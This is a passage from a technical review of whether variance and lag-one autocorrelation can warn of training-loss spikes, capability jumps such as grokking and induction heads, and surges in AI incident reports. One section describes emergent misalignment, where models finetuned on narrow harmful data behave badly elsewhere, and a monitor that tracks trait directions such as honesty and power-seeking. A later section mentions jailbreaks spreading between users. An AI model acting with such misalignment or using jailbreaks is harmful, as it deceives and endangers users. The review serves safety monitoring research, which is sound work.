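| Spectral Alignment | Qwen2.5-0.5B, high learning rate | Step 76 | Step 647 | 571 steps | No collapse in one stable run |

These lead times would be long enough to save a checkpoint, lower the learning rate or change the numerical precision. The evidence that the alarm is reliable is much weaker, because two stable runs without a false alarm are statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% per run.

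Qiu and colleagues also chose which layer to examine after looking for the source of each failure. In GPT-2, the clue that led them to the second layer appeared around step 8,000, more than a thousand steps after the alignment collapsed. Someone monitoring the run live would have had to watch every layer, which would have made false alarms more likely. Both failures were lasting explosions, so the results may not apply to the brief spikes common in the K2-Horizon logs.

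### Testing variance and AC1 on public logs

There seems to be no published test of whether the variance and AC1 of training loss change before spikes. The closest work is *Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes*, which estimates the probability of a spike within a future window. At each measured step, its method makes temporary updates on several small batches and records how much each would change the model's internal representations and its loss. In small-scale Transformer experiments, this method predicted spikes better than trends in the loss, gradient norms or update sizes did at the same number of false alarms. The paper's list of baselines does not include variance or AC1 by name.

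The K2-Horizon logs would allow a direct test. An analyst could define a spike by the robust z-score, keep only spikes that follow at least 1,000 quiet steps, and count replays of the same steps as one event. If the 403 episodes of the 7-billion-parameter model were scattered at random, about 69% would pass this filter. Clustering will probably reduce that share, but the analyst can add episodes from other models.

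For each remaining spike, the analyst would detrend the loss using only past values and compute both statistics over 500 steps. The window should end at least ten steps before the spike, since the last ten steps may already be part of it. Ending the window 100 or 500 steps before the spike would show how quickly any signal fades. If the AC1 of the loss is low, the standard error is about 0.045 for the AC1 and about 6% for the variance.

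The test should count both rises and falls in lag-one autocorrelation (AC1) as warnings. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) found that variance rose before all five simulated transitions, while AC1 rose before some and fell before others. AC1 falls before a period-doubling bifurcation, where a system starts to alternate between two values. Gradient descent does this when it overshoots a minimum.

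Each spike also needs comparison windows from the same model that are followed by at least 1,000 steps without a spike. These windows should come from a similar stage of training and a similar time after the last spike or restart. In the smallest K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate declined throughout, 91% of spike episodes began in the first 40% of the run. In the runs with a constant peak learning rate, the share was between 43% and 67%. The team suspects that a falling learning rate suppresses later spikes. Without matching by stage, any statistic that follows the learning rate could seem to predict spikes.

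To judge the result, the analyst needs to know how many spikes random alarms would catch. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies language models that start repeating themselves, compares each method with random alarms that have the same false-alarm budget. If an alarm counts as correct when a spike follows within 1,000 steps, and alarms sound on average once every 10,000 steps, random alarms would precede about 10% of spikes. For a model with 100 independent spikes, they would catch ten, give or take three, so an indicator that caught twenty would clearly beat chance. The indicator should also improve on the K2-Horizon team's own model, which already uses the gradient norm and the time since the last spike. The analyst could fix the window length and alarm threshold on one model and apply them unchanged to the others.

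AC1 will probably fail this test on the raw loss, because minibatch noise hides most of the model's own fluctuations. The paired K2-Horizon models could help remove some of that noise. Both models in a pair saw the same batches, so a batch of difficult text should raise both losses at the same step. An analyst could predict one model's loss from the other's and calculate variance and AC1 from the prediction errors. In the earlier example where a model's own fluctuations made up 1% of the variance of its loss, distinguishing AC1 from zero took about 61,000 values. If this method removed 95% of the minibatch noise and added little noise from the other model, AC1 would rise to about 0.14, and roughly 200 values would be enough.

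## Whether jumps in capability can be seen coming

Developers log the loss at every training step but test capabilities far less often, and a test score can jump while the loss declines smoothly. Some jumps come from how the score is calculated, while others are real changes inside the model. Researchers have forecast a few of these real changes in small models by measuring what the network is learning. Those forecasts don't show that the variance and lag-one autocorrelation (AC1) of the scores could also forecast jumps, because a score can become more variable just by rising.

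### Jumps and rising variance that come from the score

A steady improvement in a model's per-token accuracy can look abrupt in its score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its score is q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

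In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities arise in this way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that most of the curves became smooth when the three researchers plotted a continuous measure instead of exact matches.

The same formula magnifies fluctuations in q. A change of 0.01 in q moves the score by about 0.013 when q is 0.80 and by about 0.063 when q is 0.95. If q fluctuates by the same amount throughout training, the variance of the score becomes 22 times as large as q rises from 0.80 to 0.95. AC1 hardly changes, because multiplying all the fluctuations by the same factor does not affect it.

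Sampling error has a similar effect. If a model answers each of n independent questions correctly with probability p, its score has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. As p rises from 0.01 to 0.20, this variance grows about 16-fold, whatever the value of n, even without any slowing down in the model.

Sampling errors in separate tests are independent, so they also lower AC1. For example, a model's true accuracy might fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and an AC1 of 0.8. On a 500-question benchmark, the measured scores would have these values:

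| True accuracy | Variance (squared percentage points) | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 3.45 | 0.06 |

Variance and AC1 move in opposite directions here, which helps an analyst recognise the artefact. But if detrending leaves some of the upward drift in the series, AC1 may rise too, and the two artefacts together would look like critical slowing down.

An analyst can avoid most of this by tracking the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which has no all-or-nothing threshold. If only accuracy is available, the analyst can use the arcsine of its square root, which has a sampling variance of roughly 1/(4n) unless accuracy is very close to 0 or 1.

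Some abrupt changes remain visible in continuous measures. When Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in a short part of the run, while the loss curve stayed smooth.

### Forecasting induction heads from a precursor

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a measurement inside a model can predict when the model will develop induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage. When a token recurs, a component called an induction head finds its earlier occurrence and copies whatever came next, so after "A B … A" it predicts B.

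An induction head relies on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which records the token just before each position. Howe used this component as a precursor and raised an alarm when its strength in the first layer passed a fixed threshold.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted induction as present when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two consecutive tests. An advantage of 2 nats means that repetition made the correct token about seven times as probable. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

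| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of emergence | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best threshold on the training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, gradual improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight so that it would perform as well as possible. The threshold ranked the runs as well as the precursor did, but only because the loss crossed it when the jump was already under way. A high correlation therefore does not show that a signal is useful as a warning, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time alongside the correlation.

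The last row is the most relevant to variance and AC1. The models' copying improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement contained no information about when the jump would come. Variance and AC1 computed from capability scores would use the same kind of behavioural data. Fluctuations in the scores might still contain a signal that their level does not, but Howe did not test this.

Howe turned the precursor into a forecast by using 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, centred 975 steps after the alarm. Induction emerged within this interval in all 15 remaining runs. The times of emergence varied little, so predicting step 6,500 for every run would have been wrong by at most about 900 steps. Using the precursor reduced the maximum error to about 150 steps.

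Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. It was right in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training text, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

The interval between alarm and emergence did not stay fixed when the pace of learning changed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. The ratio of alarm time to emergence time was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the steps needed for induction to emerge.

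Howe therefore proposed a new rule, which multiplies the alarm time by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the ends of the interval. The rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate not used before, but it is much less precise. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 gives an interval from step 5,550 to 6,800.

### Testing alarms on models that cannot learn the ability

A precursor can also form in a model that never acquires the ability. To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, where induction would not help, and five single-layer models, which cannot form an induction head. The precursor raised no alarm in any of them.

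This result depended on the language. Without repetition, a previous-token head did not help the models predict, so they did not develop one. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps with prediction even when nothing repeats. Ten models could not learn induction from this language, but the precursor formed in all of them, giving ten false alarms.

Howe's combined rule, which raises an alarm only if the precursor and a small improvement in copying are both present at the same test, gave no false alarms in either language. In ten runs where the second language allowed induction, the rule's median lead time was 1,900 steps. Howe counts 33 blocked runs in total without a false alarm from the rule, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

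Public language models provide some support for the forecast. In five models from the openly released Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters, the precursor passed its threshold one to eight saved checkpoints before induction appeared. However, all five acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens, probably because they shared the same batch size and context length, so they cannot properly test whether the forecast distinguishes models that acquire induction earlier from those that acquire it later.

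The Pythia runs also show how an outlier can change when an event appears to happen. Howe first defined emergence as the moment when a run reached half of its highest score. An unusually high value late in one run raised this threshold and made the definition unusable, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds.

The method requires knowing the precursor in advance. Researchers understand unusually well how induction heads form, but Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. A developer training one very large model also has no set of similar runs to calibrate the interval with.

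### Curvature before grokking

Grokking is a natural test case for early warnings because a model can train for thousands of steps before the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) looks for a warning in the commutator defect, a measure related to curvature.

To compute the defect, Xu takes one training step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B. Xu then returns to the starting parameters and takes the steps in the opposite order. The two end points differ because curvature makes the gradients change as the parameters move. The defect is the distance between the end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths. Xu raises an alarm when the defect exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed threshold of 20.

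Xu tested this on small transformers with two tasks. In SCAN, the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how many parentheses are open. Xu counted grokking as complete when test accuracy was at least 98% at three consecutive tests. Among the runs that grokked, the alarm came before grokking was complete in 11 of 12 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs. The remaining SCAN run grokked without an alarm. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

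The longest lead times occurred because the alarm usually came early, however long grokking took. In SCAN, alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, and grokking between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Three Dyck runs with the same learning rate all had alarms at step 200 but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The alarm is therefore of little use for predicting when grokking will happen.

Xu fits a power law to the lead times. For SCAN it is

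lead time = 0.149 × T^1.18

where T is the step at which the model groks. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the lead time grows faster than T, and beyond about 39,000 steps the formula puts the alarm before the start of training. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps. The law summarises the runs Xu tested, but it cannot hold for much longer ones. Someone monitoring a live run would also not know T.

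Lead times also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. In a separate analysis of six of the runs, Xu dated grokking to the first test with at least 95% accuracy.

| Run | Step of the alarm | Lead time to 95% accuracy | Lead time to three tests at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
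| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

The difference is even larger in a Dyck run with a very high learning rate. Its accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but then oscillated and did not stay above 98% for three tests in a row until step 11,900. The lead time is zero if the event is the first time accuracy passed 98%, or 11,000 steps if it is the point where accuracy stayed there.

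The false-alarm rate is unknown. Xu trained six comparison models without weight decay and reports no false positives, but this means only that none of the six grokked, and Xu does not report whether any of them triggered the alarm. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in models that never grokked, and the alarm requires only a tenfold increase. The alarm may therefore be common in models that will never generalise.

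Xu's experiments suggest that curvature plays a part in grokking. Disturbing the parameters in ways that increased the defect made the SCAN model grok about 32% sooner and the Dyck model about 50% sooner. However, a stronger disturbance stopped the SCAN model from grokking within the time allowed, and similar disturbances had no effect in modular arithmetic. Suppressing updates outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks.

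### Whether grokking is a slow approach to a threshold

Variance and AC1 can warn of a jump if something in the model slowly approaches a threshold at which the old behaviour loses stability. The weight norm, or overall size of the weights, seemed a good candidate because it usually grows while the network memorises the training data, and weight decay then shrinks it until the network groks.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) initially found what looked like a threshold weight norm for grokking in networks learning modular addition. The norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% when they changed the amount of training data. When they changed the learning rate tenfold, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1, although the time to grok changed sevenfold.

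They then held the norm at a chosen level throughout training. The networks still grokked, including when the norm stayed above the supposed threshold, but the time they needed followed an exponential law:

time to grok ∝ exp(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at grokking. Raising the norm by 10% of that value roughly doubles the delay. Within a fixed training budget, a network with a high norm can therefore seem unable to grok when it would only need more time.

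This is evidence against a tipping point at a fixed weight norm. The norm controls how quickly grokking happens, but the value it has usually reached by the jump does not trigger the jump. However, the effect changed in networks with a normalization layer and carried over only partly to a second task. Other internal quantities could still have a threshold.

In Howe's study of 466 grokking runs, a forecaster that combined the weight norm with other measurements had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on an image-recognition task, about 60% of the delay before grokking. When Howe tested it on runs with an artificially fixed norm, the median lead time fell to zero. A simpler measurement of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on other tasks.

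Some theoretical work does find slow recovery in grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses models near the interpolation edge, the boundary of the range in which a model can fit its training data exactly. The closer a model is to this edge, the longer weights irrelevant to the true rule take to settle, which delays generalisation. But a model's distance from the edge probably depends on its size and the amount of data, and both usually stay fixed during a run. Recovery would then be slow from the start and would not slow further as the jump approached.

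Many grokking experiments also lack the random shocks that make slow recovery visible. Truong and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their networks had no minibatch noise. Even if recovery slowed in such a run, variance and lag-one autocorrelation might not rise.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) makes a more direct link to critical slowing down. It estimates the time left before grokking from spectral entropy, which is high when many components contribute to a signal and low when a few dominate. The remaining time is proportional to the entropy's distance above a critical value raised to the power 1.65, which the paper describes as consistent with critical slowing down.

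The exponent describes an acceleration. When the distance has shrunk to a tenth, only about 2% of the time remains, so the entropy falls faster and faster as it nears the critical value. The formula also does not measure recovery from disturbances, which is what critical slowing down is about.

The formula explains about half of the variation in the remaining time. The study reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, but counts from the first step at which the prediction was within 20% of the actual time. Nobody can identify that step until the model has grokked.

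### Harmful behaviour and hidden losses of ability

A jump in harmful behaviour is more urgent for a developer than a jump in arithmetic ability. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect misalignment that emerges during finetuning. They identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to other training runs converted this movement into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor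 flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

The monitor was tested on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed four of the 217 checkpoints whose measured rate was above 6%. It also wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe checkpoints, all five in runs that later became dangerous. A similar monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Despite this accuracy, the monitor usually gave no advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero. Tests at this interval would have missed a lead of less than ten steps, but so short a warning would have been of little use. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes few resources, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

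*Detection Is Not Early Warning* reports the same gap for language models that get stuck repeating themselves. In tests on one model with 24 such failures, a detector that reads the model's internal activity identified every failure but gave an early warning for only 46%. No detector based on the text or on token probabilities gave an early warning for more than 25%.

A model can also lose an ability while its usual training signals improve. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) studied encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Kakati generated the training images from three known quantities, and so could measure at any point how well a simple formula recovered them from an encoder's output.

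In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose and then fell sharply, while the training loss continued to trend downward. Kakati tracked 11 signals that do not require knowing the three quantities. After the decline began, eight of them consistently indicated that the declining encoders were better than those that did not decline.

Kakati also applied three standard methods for detecting a lasting change in a series and set their thresholds on separate runs. The table shows the best result for several signals. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the start of the decline.

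| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Runs with an alarm among 13 without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of dimensions in the output (TwoNN) | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| How quickly the output's variance falls off across directions (α-ReQ) | 9 | 5 |
| Closeness of the output to a normal distribution (SIGReg) | 9 | 2 |
| Training loss | 4 | Not reported |

Kakati picked these as the best combinations of signal and method after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would probably do worse. The methods mostly looked for changes in a signal's level or direction, and Kakati did not test the signals' variance or AC1.

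One measurement did much better, although Kakati first computed it by mistake. It compared groups of images that shared one of the three known quantities but differed in the other two, and it flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm. The decline was therefore visible in the encoder's output, but building such groups requires knowing which quantity is which, and developers of ordinary models rarely know this.

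### Benchmark drops without a loss spike

Large language models can show similar drops in capability scores. *K2-Horizon* reports a drop in its 3.7-billion-parameter model 20,000 steps into mid-training, the stage after the main training phase. At that checkpoint, the model's score fell about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss showed no spike. By the next test, both scores were higher than before the drop.

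The largest model had similar brief drops on a reasoning benchmark and a programming benchmark near the end of mid-training, again without a noticeable change in loss. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the larger drops, because even a benchmark with 1,000 independent questions would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

The K2-Horizon team does not explain the drops. The model may have become worse for a while, it may have changed how it wrote its answers so that the scoring software no longer recognised correct ones, or the evaluation may have had a fault. Rerunning the tests on the same checkpoint would reveal a one-off fault, and reading the answers would help distinguish the other two explanations.

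In each case, the training loss showed no sign of the drop when it happened, so its variance and AC1 may not have shown any either. The drops would also distort indicators computed from the scores. If a window of 34 scores has a standard deviation of 2 points and an AC1 of 0.5, a single drop of 28 points raises the variance nearly sevenfold and lowers AC1 to about 0.07.

### Direct tests of variance and AC1

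There seems to be no published test of whether the variance and lag-one autocorrelation of capability scores change before a jump. Howe reports that Notsawo and colleagues used early oscillations in the training loss to predict whether a model would grok. This method is related, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

Several studies measure fluctuations across a model's outputs at one checkpoint, which is different from the variance of a score over time. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) tracked the length of a model's solutions to individual problems during training. For each problem, the variance in length peaked just as accuracy jumped, and was low before and after.

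Such a peak gives little warning because it comes halfway through the jump. If a share p of the attempts uses a new method and the rest use an old one of a different length, the mixture adds a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. When this added variance reaches 36% of its peak, one attempt in ten already uses the new method, and a developer could see the change directly in the answers.

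Two more studies found that the fluctuations changed during the transition and not before it. Hong and Hong counted correctly spelled words in short stretches of generated text. The ratio of the variance to the mean of these counts shifted in the same part of training as the jump in word length. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found a form of critical slowing down in how long generated text takes to settle into a steady mix of word types. This slowing appeared around training step 100, at the same stage as the transition.

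*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale and looks for moments when progress across successive models speeds up, but its detection method gave many false positives on artificial data. Variance and AC1 would be hard to interpret in a series of these scores, because each value comes from a different model and there is no single system that could recover from a shock.

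In theory, a jump within a single training run may not give a warning signal either. Hong and Hong describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising solution and a generalising one. If the memorising solution is still stable when the network leaves it, the jump resembles a switch between two stable basins, which can happen without critical slowing down.

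Sparse testing is the main practical obstacle to seeing jumps coming. Estimating a low lag-one autocorrelation with a standard error of about 0.1 takes a window of about 100 scores. With one test every 5,000 steps, that window would cover 500,000 steps, more than the main training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model.

Small models are easier to test often, and Howe has released the logs of the induction experiments. The reported times are multiples of 25 steps, which suggests a test every 25 steps. If so, a model that acquires induction at step 6,500 would have about 260 earlier scores, enough for two separate windows of 100 that both end well before the jump. The scores measure the copying advantage in nats, so they avoid the artefacts of exact-match accuracy.

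In a single run, AC1 would have to change by about 0.28 between the two windows to stand out at two standard errors. Averaged over all 30 runs, a change of about 0.05 would be detectable. The experiment could therefore detect a real effect that is too weak to give warning in an individual run. An analyst would also need to make the same comparison in the blocked runs, at the same training steps, because AC1 and variance may change during training even when induction never appears.

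## Whether surges in deployment incidents can be seen coming

After a model's release, the number of reported incidents can jump within a month, as the Loss of Control Observatory's count did in July 2026. Variance and lag-one autocorrelation could warn of such a surge if some stabilising force weakened gradually beforehand and the weakening affected the counts. But counts also change when people use AI more or report a larger share of incidents, and those changes alone can raise both statistics.

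### What an incident count contains

The expected number of entries in an incident tracker is a product:

entries = harmful events per use × amount of use × share of events recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the same three factors. Their main example concerns chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using a language model to search the AI Incident Database, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events, because a few described large groups of users rather than single cases. The data therefore show a sixfold rise when entries are counted, but one enormous outlier when harmful events are counted.

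### Growth in use raises both indicators

Weekly incident counts vary by chance even when the underlying rate is constant. If incidents occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. When the underlying rate also fluctuates, its variance adds to the chance variance. The chance variation in one week is unrelated to that in the next, so it pulls the lag-one autocorrelation of the counts toward zero.

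Suppose the weekly incident rate has a mean of 4, a variance of 4 and an AC1 of 0.6. The incident counts then have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and an AC1 of 0.6 × 4/8 = 0.30. If use quadruples and nothing else changes, the mean rate rises to 16 and its variance grows sixteenfold to 64. The counts then have a variance of 16 + 64 = 80 and an AC1 of 0.6 × 64/80 = 0.48. Both indicators have risen, although each use is as safe as before.

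Multiplying the rate by k gives a variance of 4k + 4k² and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6k/(1 + k). Changing the share of events recorded by some factor has the same effect as changing use by that factor.

| What changes | k | Variance of counts | AC1 of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers record half as many events | 0.5 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 1 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Use quadruples | 4 | 80 | 0.48 |
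| Use grows a hundredfold | 100 | 40,400 | 0.59 |

The tenfold rise in variance would soon be obvious, but the rise in lag-one autocorrelation from 0.30 to 0.48 would not. Detecting that rise at two standard errors takes two separate windows of about 207 weeks each, or about eight years in total, and ChatGPT has existed for only four.

### What dividing by use corrects

Dividing the later counts by four to adjust for use brings their mean back to 4, but it doesn't remove the change in counting noise. Their variance becomes 80/16 = 5, down from 8 in the earlier counts, while AC1 stays at 0.48, still above its earlier value. Replacing a sensor with a less noisy one also lowers variance and raises AC1.

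An analyst can remove the counting noise by subtracting the mean from the variance. That leaves 8 − 4 = 4 before the growth and 80 − 16 = 64 after it. Dividing 64 by 16, the square of the fourfold growth in the mean, gives 4 again. AC1 calculated with the corrected variances is 0.6 in both periods.

This works only if the chance part is Poisson. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found variances 12 to 14 times the mean for self-driving vehicles and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The vehicle figure must describe news reports, because the monthly incident count never exceeds 4 and so cannot have a variance more than four times its mean. The 75 vehicle incidents produced 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If all the reports on an incident appeared in the same month, the variance of the report count would be at least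 7.5 times its mean even if the incident rate were steady. Counting incidents is therefore better than counting reports.

Good measures of use are also rare. California publishes how many miles companies' self-driving test vehicles travel, and Abraham and colleagues used these figures to calculate incidents per million miles. The raw counts were flat and the rate per mile declined, though the decline could easily be due to chance. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub.

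The OECD instead divides incident counts by the volume of AI news. In a January 2026 talk, its researchers reported that incident counts were rising while their share of all AI-related events in the news stayed stable (OECD, 2026). This measure partly corrects for media attention but not for how much AI is used. If stories about AI companies' share prices doubled the amount of AI news, the incident share would halve without any change in harm.

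Even a perfect measure of how much people use AI would not account for changes in what they use it for. An agent with access to someone's email can do more damage per task than a chatbot that only answers questions, so incidents per use may rise because agents become more common.

### How the main trackers collect and date incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and human editors. Each entry has an incident date and a number that shows when it was added. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports, so its count is not independent.

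According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service to group articles about the same event and language models to classify the event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. It runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. The current classification method replaced an older one in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a change in variance or lag-one autocorrelation around that date may come from the switch in method.

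Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event. If three in ten incidents were counted again the following week, weekly counts would have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.23 instead of zero, even if incidents occurred at a constant rate.

Mixing hazards with incidents causes another problem. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a prediction that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. An analyst studying harm that has already happened should filter out such entries.

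### Late reports and the newest points

Incidents often enter a database long after they happen, so the newest part of a series is incomplete. Of the first 122 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, only 41 were for incidents from those three months and 47 were for incidents from before 2026, according to Atherton's list. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched Balkan and other Southeastern European news for incidents the database had missed. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that counts for past years keep changing too.

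Reporting delays also differ by type of harm. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021 but a mean of 170 days for vehicle incidents. Their fitted curve for vehicles has a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. Under that curve, only 44% of a month's incidents have been reported by the time the month ends, compared with 64% of the previous month's and 72% of those from the month before that. A steady series would therefore appear to decline in its most recent months.

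Incomplete recording also lowers the indicators. In the example with 4 incidents a week, recording only 44% of events reduces the variance from 8 to 2.5 and AC1 from 0.30 to 0.18. This could hide a real loss of stability.

Epidemiologists often scale up recent counts to allow for missing reports, a method called nowcasting. Dividing by 0.44 restores the mean of 4, but it raises the variance to 13 and leaves AC1 at 0.18. Comparing all months at the same age is safer, for example by counting only the incidents that had entered the database within 30 days of the month's end. This requires entry dates or saved copies of the database, and it still assumes that the editors' effort stays steady. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts reporting lag, but that lag ends when the first news report appears, not when an editor adds the incident.

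### Incidents that spread and the evidence from epidemics

Some incidents can cause others. A user who sees a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) online may copy it and post the result. Suppose each incident leads on average to R more in the following week, and 2 others occur each week for unrelated reasons. If R is below 1, the weekly count fluctuates around an equilibrium mean of 2/(1 − R). Its lag-one autocorrelation is R, and its variance is the mean divided by 1 − R². Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9 and the variance from 5.3 to 105.

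This is real critical slowing down, but the mean also rises, from 4 to 20, and is much easier to estimate. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) also notes that the mean is often a more direct predictor for this type of threshold.

Epidemics cross the same threshold when R, the average number of people each case infects, rises above one. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues tested ten indicators, including variance and autocorrelation, in 27 European countries (*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, 2022). They estimated R from daily case reports and analysed the period from R's lowest point after the first wave to its peak in the second. In theory, nine of the ten should have risen. Of the 270 trends, 22 were significantly upward and 61 significantly downward.

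Simulations suggested why. When R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days and then rose slowly, variance and autocorrelation increased as expected. When R stayed low for only 25 days and returned to 1 within another 50, most indicators performed poorly. Cases from the first wave were still declining and their fluctuations were shrinking, which hid any effect of slower recovery. In the real data, R typically took only 42 days to rise from its lowest point to its peak. Dablander and colleagues concluded that the theory applies only when outside conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery.

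The usual significance test almost never detected the approaching wave in the fast simulations, because it compared falling indicators with surrogates that had no trend on average. A fall in the indicators could not serve as the alarm either, because they also fell when no second wave followed.

AI incidents probably resemble the fast simulations more than the slow ones. After a developer blocks one jailbreak, reports of it may still be declining when users discover the next. The threshold can also move within a day if a new model version makes an old jailbreak work again.

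### Publication bias and false alarms

Epidemics have a well-understood threshold and much better data than AI incidents do. The failure of early warning signals before COVID-19's second wave therefore deserves more weight than the high success rate in the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues, who themselves suspected publication bias.

A 2026 honey bee study found that some signals came several weeks before changes in hive temperature, but it could not establish useful lead times because the sample was small and the dates of collapse were uncertain. According to the study, even an imperfect alarm a month early might help a beekeeper who can act cheaply.

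*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compares icing events with control times from the same season and time of day, which many studies fail to do. The AUROC was 0.548 for variance and 0.560 for AC1, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Variance or AC1 rose before some icing events but fell or showed no clear change before others, so reporting only the rises would have made the method look successful.

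Monitoring many kinds of harm leads to more false alarms. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive only intermittent coverage. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Intermittent themes would probably produce more false alarms because they combine quiet months with bursts.

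Pooling all the themes reduces the number of tests but can hide the signal, since *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* shows that stable components mask an unstable one. Suppose the jailbreak incidents above, whose AC1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, are added to other incidents with a combined variance of 500 and no autocorrelation. The AC1 of the total rises only from about 0.005 to 0.16, and its variance rises by only a fifth.

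### Gradual and sudden causes

A deployed model can become less reliable gradually, as its users or the data they give it change. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether a monitor can detect this drift before it does harm, using models that classify graphs (networks of nodes and links). Their monitor tracked which kinds of links the model relied on and raised an alarm when that pattern changed. It did not use variance or AC1.

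Each model gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Szandala and Raczkowski counted a failure when the share of sets that included the right answer fell significantly. The table shows medians over 30 runs for each type of change.

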